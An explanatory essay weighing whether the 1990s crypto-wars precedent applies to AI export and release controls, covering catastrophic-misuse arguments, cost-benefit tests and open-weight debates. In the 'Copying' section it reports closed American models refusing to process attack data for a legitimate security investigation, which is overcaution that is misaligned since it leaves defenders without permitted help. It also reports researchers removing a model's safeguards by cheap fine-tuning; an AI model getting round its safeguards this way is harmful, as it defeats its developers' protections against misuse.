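# Catastrophic misuse and the case for AI controls: how far the crypto wars precedent applies

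## Encryption controls in the 1990s and proposed AI controls today

The crypto wars were disputes over government limits on encryption, mainly in the United States, that ran from the 1970s to 2000 and have recurred at intervals since. ("Crypto" here means cryptography, not cryptocurrency.) Until 1996 the US government classed most encryption products as munitions and required companies to get permission before exporting them. In January 2000 it dropped most of the restrictions. Governments now face a similar decision about AI models, which people can also copy and send as software. Some people want controls on capable models because such a model might help someone cause mass deaths, whereas encryption mainly protects its users. Others reply that officials made the same arguments about encryption, and that AI controls would fail or do harm for the same reasons encryption controls did.

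### What encryption does

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, which the sender's software combines with the text using a fixed procedure called the algorithm. The result looks like noise until the recipient's software reverses the procedure with its own key. The algorithm can be public, because an eavesdropper who knows it still has to find the key. If the algorithm has no flaw, that means trying one key after another.

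The time needed to try every key depends on the key's length, measured in bits (binary digits). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and Diffie and Landau (2000) estimate in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a personal computer of 1992 could have tried them all in about a month. A 56-bit search takes 2<sup>16</sup>, or roughly 65,000, times longer, so the same computer would have needed over 5,000 years, though many computers can share the work. By the end of the 1990s customers wanted 128-bit keys, which are too long for anyone to search. Encryption that nobody, including governments, can break in practice without the key is usually called strong encryption.

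For most of the twentieth century, armies and governments were almost the only buyers of encryption. In the 1970s, the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which used a 56-bit key, for its own unclassified but sensitive data. In the same decade academics, including Diffie, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met set up a private channel over an open line. Banks and then internet businesses came to depend on both. This made it hard for officials to distinguish commercial from military encryption because, as Diffie and Landau point out, a system good enough for a very large bank transfer looks just like one good enough for a top-secret message. For a while the government tried to separate the two by key length, much as calibre separates hunting rifles from artillery.

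### The US controls, from the munitions list to 2000

Congress never passed a law on what encryption Americans could use within the United States, and nobody in government seriously tried to get one. The government relied on export control, which requires a government licence before a product, software or technical knowledge goes to a foreign country or foreign person.

How strictly a product was controlled depended heavily on which of two lists it was on. The State Department ran the Munitions List, meant for weapons, and the Commerce Department ran a list of "dual-use" goods, which had both civilian and military uses. Encryption started out on the Munitions List. *Export Controls* (1996), by a National Research Council panel, compared the two regimes. State could refuse a licence on grounds as general as the national interest, with no deadline or judicial review. Commerce had 120 days to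 decide, needed specific grounds to refuse, and had to consider whether foreign customers could buy something equivalent elsewhere. Courts could also review its decisions.

The panel concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies built. "Delay" is accurate because senior intelligence officials already accepted that their ability to read other people's messages would shrink in the long run.

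The export controls also affected the American market, although they did not formally apply to it. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want the expense of building two versions of every product, so it often sold the weak, exportable version at home too.

The State Department began loosening the rules in 1983, one category at a time. Banks could get encryption of any strength for moving money. The best-known concession came in 1992, when the government agreed to fast approval for mass-market software with keys of no more than 40 bits. (The National Research Council panel lists this as an agreement with the Software Publishers Association; Diffie and Landau name the other party as RSA Data Security, which owned the two approved algorithms.) To qualify for fast approval, a company had to encrypt sample data from the State Department and return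 the correct result, which proved that the product used the approved algorithm.

A 40-bit key was poor protection for anything that had to stay secret for longer than a month, and the next proposal tried to offer better protection without shutting the police out. On 16 April 1993 the White House, in *Public Encryption Management* (1993), announced the Clipper chip, a government-designed microcircuit for scrambling telephone calls. It used key escrow, a design in which someone keeps a copy of the decryption key where the government can obtain it. Each chip had a serial number and a unique key of its own, plus a "family" key for reading serial numbers. Along with the scrambled call it sent the caller's message key, locked with the chip's unique key, and the serial number, locked with the family key. To listen in, the police would:

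1. get a court order and record the scrambled call;
2. use the family key to read the chip's serial number;
3. take that number and the court order to two separate custodians, each holding one part of the chip's unique key;
4. put the parts together, unlock the caller's message key, and with it unlock the call.

The Clipper scheme was voluntary. The government kept the algorithm classified but offered to let outside experts inspect it, and the Justice Department planned to buy several thousand of the devices to get the market going. The White House did not say whether it would restrict stronger encryption by law if people didn't want Clipper, only that this was a fundamental question for a wider policy review. The government adopted Clipper as a standard, with an 80-bit key, but hardly anyone bought it. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the plan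 had failed by 1996, after heavy public opposition and the discovery by the researcher Matt Blaze and others of a basic flaw in the chip's security.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The move initially relaxed the rules less than it appeared to. His memorandum, released as *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), kept the controls in place for all destinations, with case-by-case review. He also ordered Commerce to treat encryption source code, the human-readable text of a program, as a product rather than as information, on the ground that what matters about code is its function. Posting such code on an internet site that foreigners could reach would count as an export unless whoever posted it took adequate precautions against transfer abroad.

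For two years Commerce also let companies export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery", a new name for escrow. In September 1998 it relaxed the 56-bit rules further. A year later, as a bill to loosen the controls headed to the House floor, Vice President Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself.

On 14 January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration published new rules in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers nearly anywhere, generally after a technical review. They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online after emailing the Bureau its web address. Sales of non-retail products to foreign governments still needed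 a licence, and the embargoes on seven states that the US listed as supporters of terrorism did not change.

### AI models and their weights

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of mathematical operations. The weights are the numbers that determine what those operations produce. Developers set them through training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights as the program processes huge quantities of data, until the outputs improve. Before training, the outputs are close to meaningless. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), written by the same Commerce Department office under its later name, explains why controls came to focus on weights. The design of a model is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while training a new set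 of weights is expensive. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

The 1990s counterpart of an AI model's weights is the encryption program, because each contains the whole capability. An encryption key, like weights, consists of numbers that someone might steal, but it opens only one person's messages.

Developers release models in two ways. With a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and people use the model over the internet, so the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and modify them, including any restraints the developer trained in, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a prominent open-weight model.

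Four kinds of control are at issue:

- Licences for weights. A developer would need permission to send a model's weights abroad, much as a software company once did for encryption.
- Limits on access to hosted models. The weights stay where they are, and the government restricts who may use the model, for instance by nationality.
- Mandatory testing before release. One proposal, in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, is to let any model onto the US market, open-weight ones included, only if it passes tests for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control.
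- Restrictions on open release. A government could forbid its own developers to publish the weights of certain models. It cannot do that to foreign developers, so in their case it would have to discourage or forbid people at home from using the models.

The United States also controls exports of the advanced chips that developers need to train AI models. That policy has a longer record and raises different problems, because chips are physical goods that cannot be sent over the internet.

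### Where US policy stands

The US government has considered or tried a version of nearly all of these. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and approved users. One reason it gave was that a model could help non-experts design and produce chemical or biological weapons. The bureau added no new limits on using hosted models from abroad, and it exempted open-weight models entirely, which it described as its general practice. In 1996, by contrast, Clinton made the public posting of encryption code count as an export.

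Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule two days before that deadline, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. Companies therefore never had to comply with the licence requirement for weights, and there is no record of how it worked in practice. The formal repeal seems to have come only in late 2026. Gayed (2026) reported it on 2 December in an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. A new rule that took effect on 19 November tightens the controls on chips and on renting them remotely, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

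The US government extended controls to hosted models in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the order after eighteen days.

Kimi K3 was then released and performed close to the best American models at a much lower price. Within days, officials were again discussing how to keep Chinese open-weight models out of American companies. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the options under discussion: limits on government purchasing, official security warnings, and the Entity List, a blacklist that would in effect have barred Americans from using the developers' technology without a licence. Uren (2026) notes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently weighing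 its own export restrictions on the same models.

Little of this has become policy. In August the White House settled on a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text rules out any reading that would restrict open models already released. As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over claims that it had copied American models (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The newest idea is milder still. In November, Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that officials had discussed requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would apply to Airbnb, whose customer-service agent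 runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

### The question

When the White House defended the Clipper chip, it warned that encryption could shield terrorists and drug dealers. Encryption would have made those people harder to catch, but the fear about AI is that a model could supply part of a weapon, and that the deaths could run to thousands or millions. Some of the reasons the encryption controls failed, such as the ease of copying software, have nothing to do with how much harm was at stake. Others rested on weighing the controls' benefits against their drawbacks, and a large enough harm could change the result.

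## The case that catastrophic misuse justifies AI controls

Someone can believe that the encryption controls were a mistake and still want controls on AI models. The argument for treating the two differently has five premises:

1. Encryption can hide a crime, but it does not supply the means to commit one.
2. A capable AI model may supply expertise that a would-be mass killer lacks.
3. The worst attacks that AI might make possible would kill far more people than the crimes that encryption helps to hide.
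4. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
5. Only a few models are capable enough to be dangerous, so controls can leave the rest alone.

If all five hold, controls on those few models could do more good than harm, even though the encryption controls did not. Much of the support for the argument comes from people who wrote about weapons and disasters and mentioned encryption only in passing or not at all.

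### Expertise and scale

A terrorist cell with encrypted phones still has to find explosives and someone who knows how to use them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI could provide the know-how. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes his January 2026 essay, in which he reasons that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that the risk has stayed fairly low because only a small number of highly trained people have the ability. A disturbed loner can shoot people at a school but probably can't release a plague. If everyone had an expert-level model, people with the motive would no longer need the training.

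In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They expect that a similar group with AI help could do far worse, because a model could guide its members through designing a pathogen, finding the materials to make it, and spreading it. They also say that some models without safeguards already beat experts on tests of virology knowledge. These test results are weak evidence about a model's usefulness in an attack, since answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one.

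Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, thinks Amodei doesn't go far enough. AI agents can carry out tasks, not just describe them, so he imagines an angry teenager telling an agent to design a lethal virus and find a laboratory that will mail him a sample. The scenario requires a laboratory that would make the virus without asking questions, and governments could police laboratories without restricting the model.

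The classic argument about scale predates today's models. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that a battery, a metal object and some glass were enough.

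Secrecy would probably fail. In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and some of them would work it out anyway. A government could try to ban the materials, but one of them is glass, which is everywhere. Once the method was out, Bostrom thinks, hundreds of people might each destroy a city, out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen. He calls the people who would do such things at almost any cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". They are a tiny fraction of humanity, and they matter only when the means of destruction become easy to get.

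Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

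For AI, the most relevant case is one he calls "moderately easy bio-doom". If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. So an AI model could create this risk by bringing a very large attack within reach of a small, patient group, even if mass killing remained difficult.

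In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that people keep warning that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or hacking, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend. This is a fair objection to the hypothesis as a forecast. But the lack of a trend is less reassuring about a capability that no small group has had before, because data on past attacks would not predict it.

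Bostrom's paper also gives some reason to doubt premise 1. His general remedy, if mass destruction becomes easy, is surveillance close enough to catch people while they prepare, and he notes in passing that the spread of encryption makes the online part of this surveillance harder to foresee. If AI did let small groups plan attacks on this scale, their encrypted messages would hide much worse plans than before. Anyone who accepts premises 2 and 3 therefore has a somewhat stronger reason to restrict encryption too, unless controls on the models work well enough to make that unnecessary.

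### Irreversible release, and how many models matter

Premise 4 is true, but it was equally true of encryption programs. AI models differ from them when premise 4 is combined with premise 3. If a government wrongly allows the release of an encryption program, some criminals become permanently harder to catch, whereas a wrongly released model might permanently put a weapon of mass destruction within reach of more people.

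In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Keeping a model hosted is such an option, because the developer can wait to see whether the model turns out to be dangerous before publishing weights that cannot be withdrawn. In the meantime, people forgo whatever they would have done with the weights.

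Premise 5 departs further from the 1990s, when banks and internet businesses all wanted the same strong encryption that worried the government. Supporters of AI controls hope to set a threshold that most developers would never reach. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, from testing entirely. The number of models above the threshold depends on how quickly ordinary models catch up with today's best ones.

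The argument also assumes that wide access helps attackers more than defenders, though the five premises leave this out. Hendrycks and colleagues make the assumption explicit in a rule for any dual-use technology, under which technology that favours defenders should be allowed to spread. Technology that favours attackers should be limited if the harm could grow into a catastrophe, but they call the matter debatable if the harm would stay local. They would restrict AI help with biological weapons because cures take a long time to develop, and AI help with attacks on critical infrastructure because power and water systems can run for years on software with known flaws.

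Even some supporters of open access seem to accept this argument for biology. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had argued that spreading AI power widely would keep people safe, but he made an exception for biological threats, as David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute points out in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*.

### What supporters would control

Hendrycks and colleagues call their approach nonproliferation, which means reducing risk by preventing most people from getting a capability. They would track advanced chips, protect the weights of the most capable models from theft, and have developers block dangerous requests. Customers with a good reason for fuller access, such as virologists, could get it after identity checks.

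They would settle for stopping terrorists and disloyal employees, because they think securing weights against the best foreign intelligence services would take years and drive away many of the researchers American companies rely on. At most of these companies, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. In their view, publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower through theft, because terrorists are much more likely to use a biological weapon than a superpower is. They describe nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives governments time to stockpile protective equipment and make infrastructure harder to attack.

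In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, during the debate over Chinese open-weight models, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about biological or cyber attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries less about misuse than about authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI, which he wants to counter with controls on chips and action against companies that copy American models on an industrial scale.

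To address misuse, he wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would look for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks, meaning the risk that a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Testing would have to be worldwide to be effective. He thinks including China may be possible because biological weapons threaten it too.

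He doubts that open access favours defenders, mainly because of biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy even in the best case. He presents this as a worry that testing still has to settle.

Amodei's position is further from a ban than his critics suggested, but perhaps not as far as it sounds. Mandatory testing has force only if a model that fails stays unreleased. Developers can add monitoring to a hosted model that fails and test it again. But if an open-weight model has a dangerous capability that nobody knows how to remove or lock, the rule would amount to a ban on releasing it. Anthropic sells hosted models and would gain if open-weight competitors faced delays. Amodei mentions that people have accused the company of having this motive,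 which he denies.

### The cost-benefit test

The benefit of a control depends on how far it lowers the risk, which may be much less than the size of the risk. A simple version of the test is that a control is worth having if:

(fall in the yearly probability of an attack) × (loss if the attack happens) > (yearly cost of the control)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a control cuts the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people by 1 in 10,000. It would save an expected 1,000 lives a year (10,000,000 × 1/10,000). A control on attacks that kill 100 people each would have to prevent ten of them every year to save as many. The comparison with encryption therefore depends heavily on the size of the worst case.

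Nobody could tell from the record whether a control on catastrophic attacks was having any effect, because it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of preventing even one over seventy years. The effect of a control that prevented ten attacks a year would show up in crime statistics.

To compare lives with costs, economists put a value on small reductions in the risk of death, usually several million dollars per life saved. At $7 million per life, the 1,000 lives are worth $7 billion a year, so the control would pass a cost-benefit test if it cost less than that. The cost has to include the expense of running the control and the value of the research and business it prevents.

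The calculation assumes that the control stops everyone who would have used the model in an attack. If it stops only a tenth of them, because the others can download a similar model from abroad, the gain falls to 100 lives a year, the same as preventing one of the smaller attacks. Even that estimate may be too high. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to commit mass murder might cut the risk from a very destructive technology by only 5 or 10 per cent, because in some cases a single remaining person would be enough.

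The control might also create a catastrophic risk. Suppose it keeps a useful model from vaccine researchers and so raises by 1 in 10,000 the yearly chance of a natural pandemic that kills 10 million people. That would cancel out an equal reduction in the risk from misuse, even before counting the control's costs. A government that abused its power over AI could do comparable harm. Nobody can directly measure a risk of 1 in 10,000, so supporters of a control can't fairly count the speculative disasters it might prevent and ignore those it might cause.

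Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge known for applying economics to law, tried a related calculation for bioterrorism in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of the book, goes through the figures. Posner imagined an attack that killed 100 million Americans. Valuing each life at $7 million gave a loss of $700 trillion, which he raised to $1 quadrillion to account for other harms. The government was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention. Dividing the spending by the loss gives two in a million, which Posner treated as the yearly probability of an attack at which the spending would be about right. He thought the real probability was much higher, so the government should do more.

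Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objected that, in a talk on his book, Posner never estimated the real probability. He also left out most of the relevant spending. Counting intelligence, military action against terrorists and medical research, Reason guessed that the country was already protecting itself as if the yearly chance were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

Parson agreed with Posner that the true probability was probably well above two in a million, and guessed somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year. But he found a more basic fault in Posner's ratio, which compares total spending with the total loss and leaves out whether more spending would reduce the risk. If no available measure can reduce the risk, the right amount to spend is nothing, however terrible the attack would be.

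Parson also noticed that Posner dropped the calculation when he made his recommendations. Most measures against bioterrorism restrict scientific research or civil liberties, and Posner didn't try to quantify those losses. Parson thought some restrictions might well be justified, but was deeply sceptical about whom to trust with the decision. AI controls raise the same difficulty, because much of the harm they do may also be to research and liberty.

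### Whether a large enough loss would justify anything

Almost any control seems justified if the potential loss is large enough. If a disaster would kill a billion people instead of 10 million, a control that cuts the annual risk by only one in a million still saves 1,000 expected lives a year. Nobody could tell a cut that small from none at all, so an official who wanted a control could always defend it by describing a worse disaster.

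London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* recounts US Vice President Dick Cheney's response, as reported by the journalist Ron Suskind, to a possible link between Pakistani scientists and al-Qaida. Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our ...". Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) complained that Posner also seemed to give up on probabilities when he discussed terrorism. When someone suggested that a car was more likely to kill him than a terrorist, Posner asked how he could know.

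Bostrom's paper shows how far the reasoning can go. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the feeds for signs of an attack. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. On equipment costs alone, it would easily pass the test. Bostrom doesn't recommend building it and warns that it could protect despots from rebellion. He gives no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

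One reply is that Cheney's rule is not cost-benefit reasoning, because treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by a hundred. An ordinary cost-benefit test would weight the loss by its actual probability, and would still require evidence that the response reduced the risk.

Another reply limits which disasters count. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) discusses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends it only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, people lose little by avoiding it, and the threat is credible, not just imaginable. A biological attack has a better claim to be credible than many imagined disasters, since Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida both tried to get biological weapons. Showing that AI makes such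 an attack much more likely would take separate evidence. Sunstein also finds the credibility condition awkward, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already roughly judged its probability.

The condition that people lose little is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and that precautions can create dangers of their own. This is a strong objection to a general ban but a much weaker one to tests for a handful of models, because an enormous possible loss can justify a narrow control that sacrifices little without justifying a sweeping one. Premise 5 therefore does more than premise 3 to answer the objection.

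Sunstein thinks governments have some reason to lean towards precaution. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argued that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and that politicians may delay acting when the costs come now and the benefits much later.

When the probabilities are uncertain but not completely unknown, he suggests working out where a measure breaks even. At $7 million per life, an attack that kills 10 million people is a loss of $70 trillion. A testing programme that cost $70 million a year would break even if it cut the yearly risk of such an attack by one in a million. A ban on open-weight models that cost the economy $70 billion a year would have to cut it by one in 1,000. These costs are made up too, but they show how much more evidence a ban would need. If every plausible estimate of the cut is above the break-even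 point, the government can go ahead without knowing the exact figure. If the estimates fall on both sides, the calculation can't settle whether to go ahead. That may well be the case for a ban on open-weight models, which could cut the risk by almost nothing if attackers can easily get a similar model elsewhere, and by much more if they can't.

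## The case that the crypto wars precedent still applies

Many opponents of AI controls think attackers would easily get a similar model elsewhere, and they cite the 1990s as evidence. That is only one of four lessons they draw from the crypto wars:

- Nobody can contain software that people can copy.
- Restrictions bind defenders, who obey them, but not attackers.
- Code is speech, so the government needs a very good reason to stop people sharing it.
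- People should be free to build and use lawful technology that gives the government no point of control.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. If the claims about copying and defenders are right, AI controls won't work. The claims about speech and government power would be reasons to oppose the controls even if they did work.

### Copying

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) made an early version of the copying argument without mentioning encryption. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. He pointed out that a model's weights are "just a bunch of numbers". If AI became as powerful as the white paper warned it might, everyone who wanted money or power would want the full model, not the restricted service offered to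 the public. Some would get the weights through bribery or blackmail and pass them around. Others would train their own for perhaps $100 million, which he thought hundreds of companies could afford. He also expected limits on computing power to fail, because volunteers could pool their gaming hardware over the internet and a government would have to monitor personal computers to stop them.

Rivals did catch up with the leading American models, but they were companies such as Moonshot AI, not volunteers. Howard's belief that there was plenty of time has held up less well. He cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1 per cent. Less than two years later, President Biden's former AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, told Ezra Klein in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that he expected something close to it within about four years. Howard wanted governments to wait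 and learn before regulating, which is harder to defend if dangerous capabilities arrive quickly.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restrictions can make things worse. He thinks no single country can contain open-weight models, and that people who lose access will move from services that can be audited to places nobody monitors. In a survey he cites, 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their organisation had banned. Smugglers also got at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips around US export controls in about eight months. He points out that keeping weights private doesn't always protect a model's safeguards. Researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model with as few as ten training examples, for under 20 cents, using OpenAI's own paid customisation service.

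The survey is weak evidence, because ignoring an employer's ban on a public website is much easier than obtaining weights that a developer has never released. The smuggling shows that people evaded a control, but the control may still have slowed Chinese developers. Officials in the 1990s also wanted delay, which can be worthwhile even when everyone knows it is temporary.

How long a restriction on an AI model remains effective depends on competitors. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, experts quoted in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* expected other companies and open-weight developers to match those models before long.

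### Defenders and attackers

In July 2026, Coin Center, which campaigns for cryptocurrency, used the Clipper chip to argue that safety rules can weaken defenders. In *America Should Out-Open China*, Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper (2026) wrote that criminals and hostile states would never have volunteered for encryption that the US government could unlock. Strong encryption already existed, so only people who cooperated with the scheme would have ended up with the weaker product. The paper calls such safety rules "friendly fire". Its AI example is Hugging Face, which hosts open models and used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in because closed American ones refused to process the attack data.

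The comparison is looser than Coin Center suggests. A criminal who refused Clipper was protecting his own messages and could use other products. Someone who wants AI help with an attack gains nothing by refusing a restricted model unless he can get an equally capable unrestricted one. The argument about defenders therefore depends heavily on the argument about copying.

A restriction can also favour defenders if it gives them the capability first. Anthropic had initially limited its most capable models to a small group of partners, who could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. The government's June order instead put foreign defenders at a disadvantage.

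### Code as speech

In the 1990s, EFF challenged the encryption controls in the Bernstein case and helped establish that the First Amendment protects code as speech. In June 2026, EFF applied that principle to the order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. EFF calls it an executive order, but it was a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. Fable 5 was a public version that blocked certain answers about biology and cybersecurity, but officials believed users could get around the blocks.

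EFF thought the order was arbitrary. In its view, Mythos was at most a modest improvement on other models, whose developers faced only a voluntary scheme for government testing before release. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. EFF left open whether the order was another punishment or a mistake, but argued that export controls are especially easy to abuse when one official can impose them without clear standards.

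EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited rules, as long as the rules are rational, even-handed and no more burdensome than necessary. Its claim is therefore narrower than "the government can't regulate code".

The 1990s principle is also an imperfect fit for the June order. Encryption researchers wanted to publish source code that other people could read and learn from. Anthropic had not published its weights and did not want to, so the order stopped people from using a service. A ban on releasing open weights would be a closer match, although nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. EFF itself says AI models raise new questions.

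### Technology without a control point

Van Valkenburgh and colleagues also make the broadest of the four arguments, that open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency are all part of one fight over whether lawful technology may exist without a "government-accessible chokepoint". Clipper would have created such a chokepoint in the two custodians who held the keys. A hosted model has one too, as was clear when Anthropic responded to the June order by shutting both models down for everyone.

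Van Valkenburgh and colleagues concede that technology without such a control point will help criminals as well as dissidents. But they argue that because people are fallible, concentrated power is more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates". They think governments should punish crimes instead of controlling everyone's tools. Howard likewise feared that a few companies with full access to the best models could become more powerful than any state. He preferred to regulate how people use AI, especially in risky fields such as medicine, and to secure the laboratories and DNA printers that an attacker would need.

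The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's account of a White House meeting seems to show how much control officials wanted. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met senior staff there in May 2024. In July, Fortune (2024) reported Andreessen's claim that they had warned the staff that regulating AI as a technology might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. An official supposedly replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. Andreessen called his quotation of the official "verbatim".

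Andreessen discussed the meetings again that December on The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. They had left him "very scared" and helped persuade him to endorse Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

Accounts of what the official said differ. In the July version, the government would classify any mathematics it thought was "leading in a bad direction". By January 2025, in an interview quoted by Mind Matters, Andreessen said the official had told them the government would do it "if we need to". In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz recalled the official saying only that the government could restrict mathematics, as it had restricted nuclear physics in the 1940s. Andreessen's first version sounds much more like a threat than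 Horowitz's description of a government power.

No official appears to have publicly denied the physics remark. The denials concern another of Andreessen's claims, that the administration planned to limit AI to two or three large companies. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had been in meetings with the administration and had never heard of such a plan. Klein did not ask Buchanan about physics, but Buchanan told him that he had met Andreessen once and that they had discussed startups and competition, and he defended the administration's record on both.

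Two people who were present remember a remark of this kind, so an official probably made one, though the two are business partners and opposed the administration's policies. The remark did not become policy. A government review published in about July 2024 found no evidence yet that would justify restricting open-weight models, and the January 2025 export rule exempted them.

### The July 2026 open letter

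Most of the technology industry came out against restrictions in July 2026, but it chose a precedent other than the crypto wars. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the arrival of Kimi K3 and talk in Washington of action against Chinese models prompted an open letter. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reports that Microsoft organised the letter and counts 235 signatories by 2 August. He thought its purpose was to head off limits on open models, which seemed a reasonable worry after the Fable 5 order.

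Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) originally had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Palantir, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and a later copy from Microsoft (2026) also lists Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggested that a company's position tends to follow from how it makes money. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips when there are more models to run. But Google and OpenAI signed even though they mostly sell access to closed models.

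The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a released model and modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that the government should base protections on demonstrated harms. The only attacks they discuss are cyberattacks, and they don't mention biological weapons, the main example used by supporters of controls.

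They begin with the open-source software movement of the 1980s and never mention encryption. The movement's pioneers were challenging companies that kept their code secret, not a government that thought the code was dangerous. Their success is good evidence that shared software can be useful and secure, but it doesn't show whether a government can contain software or when it should try.

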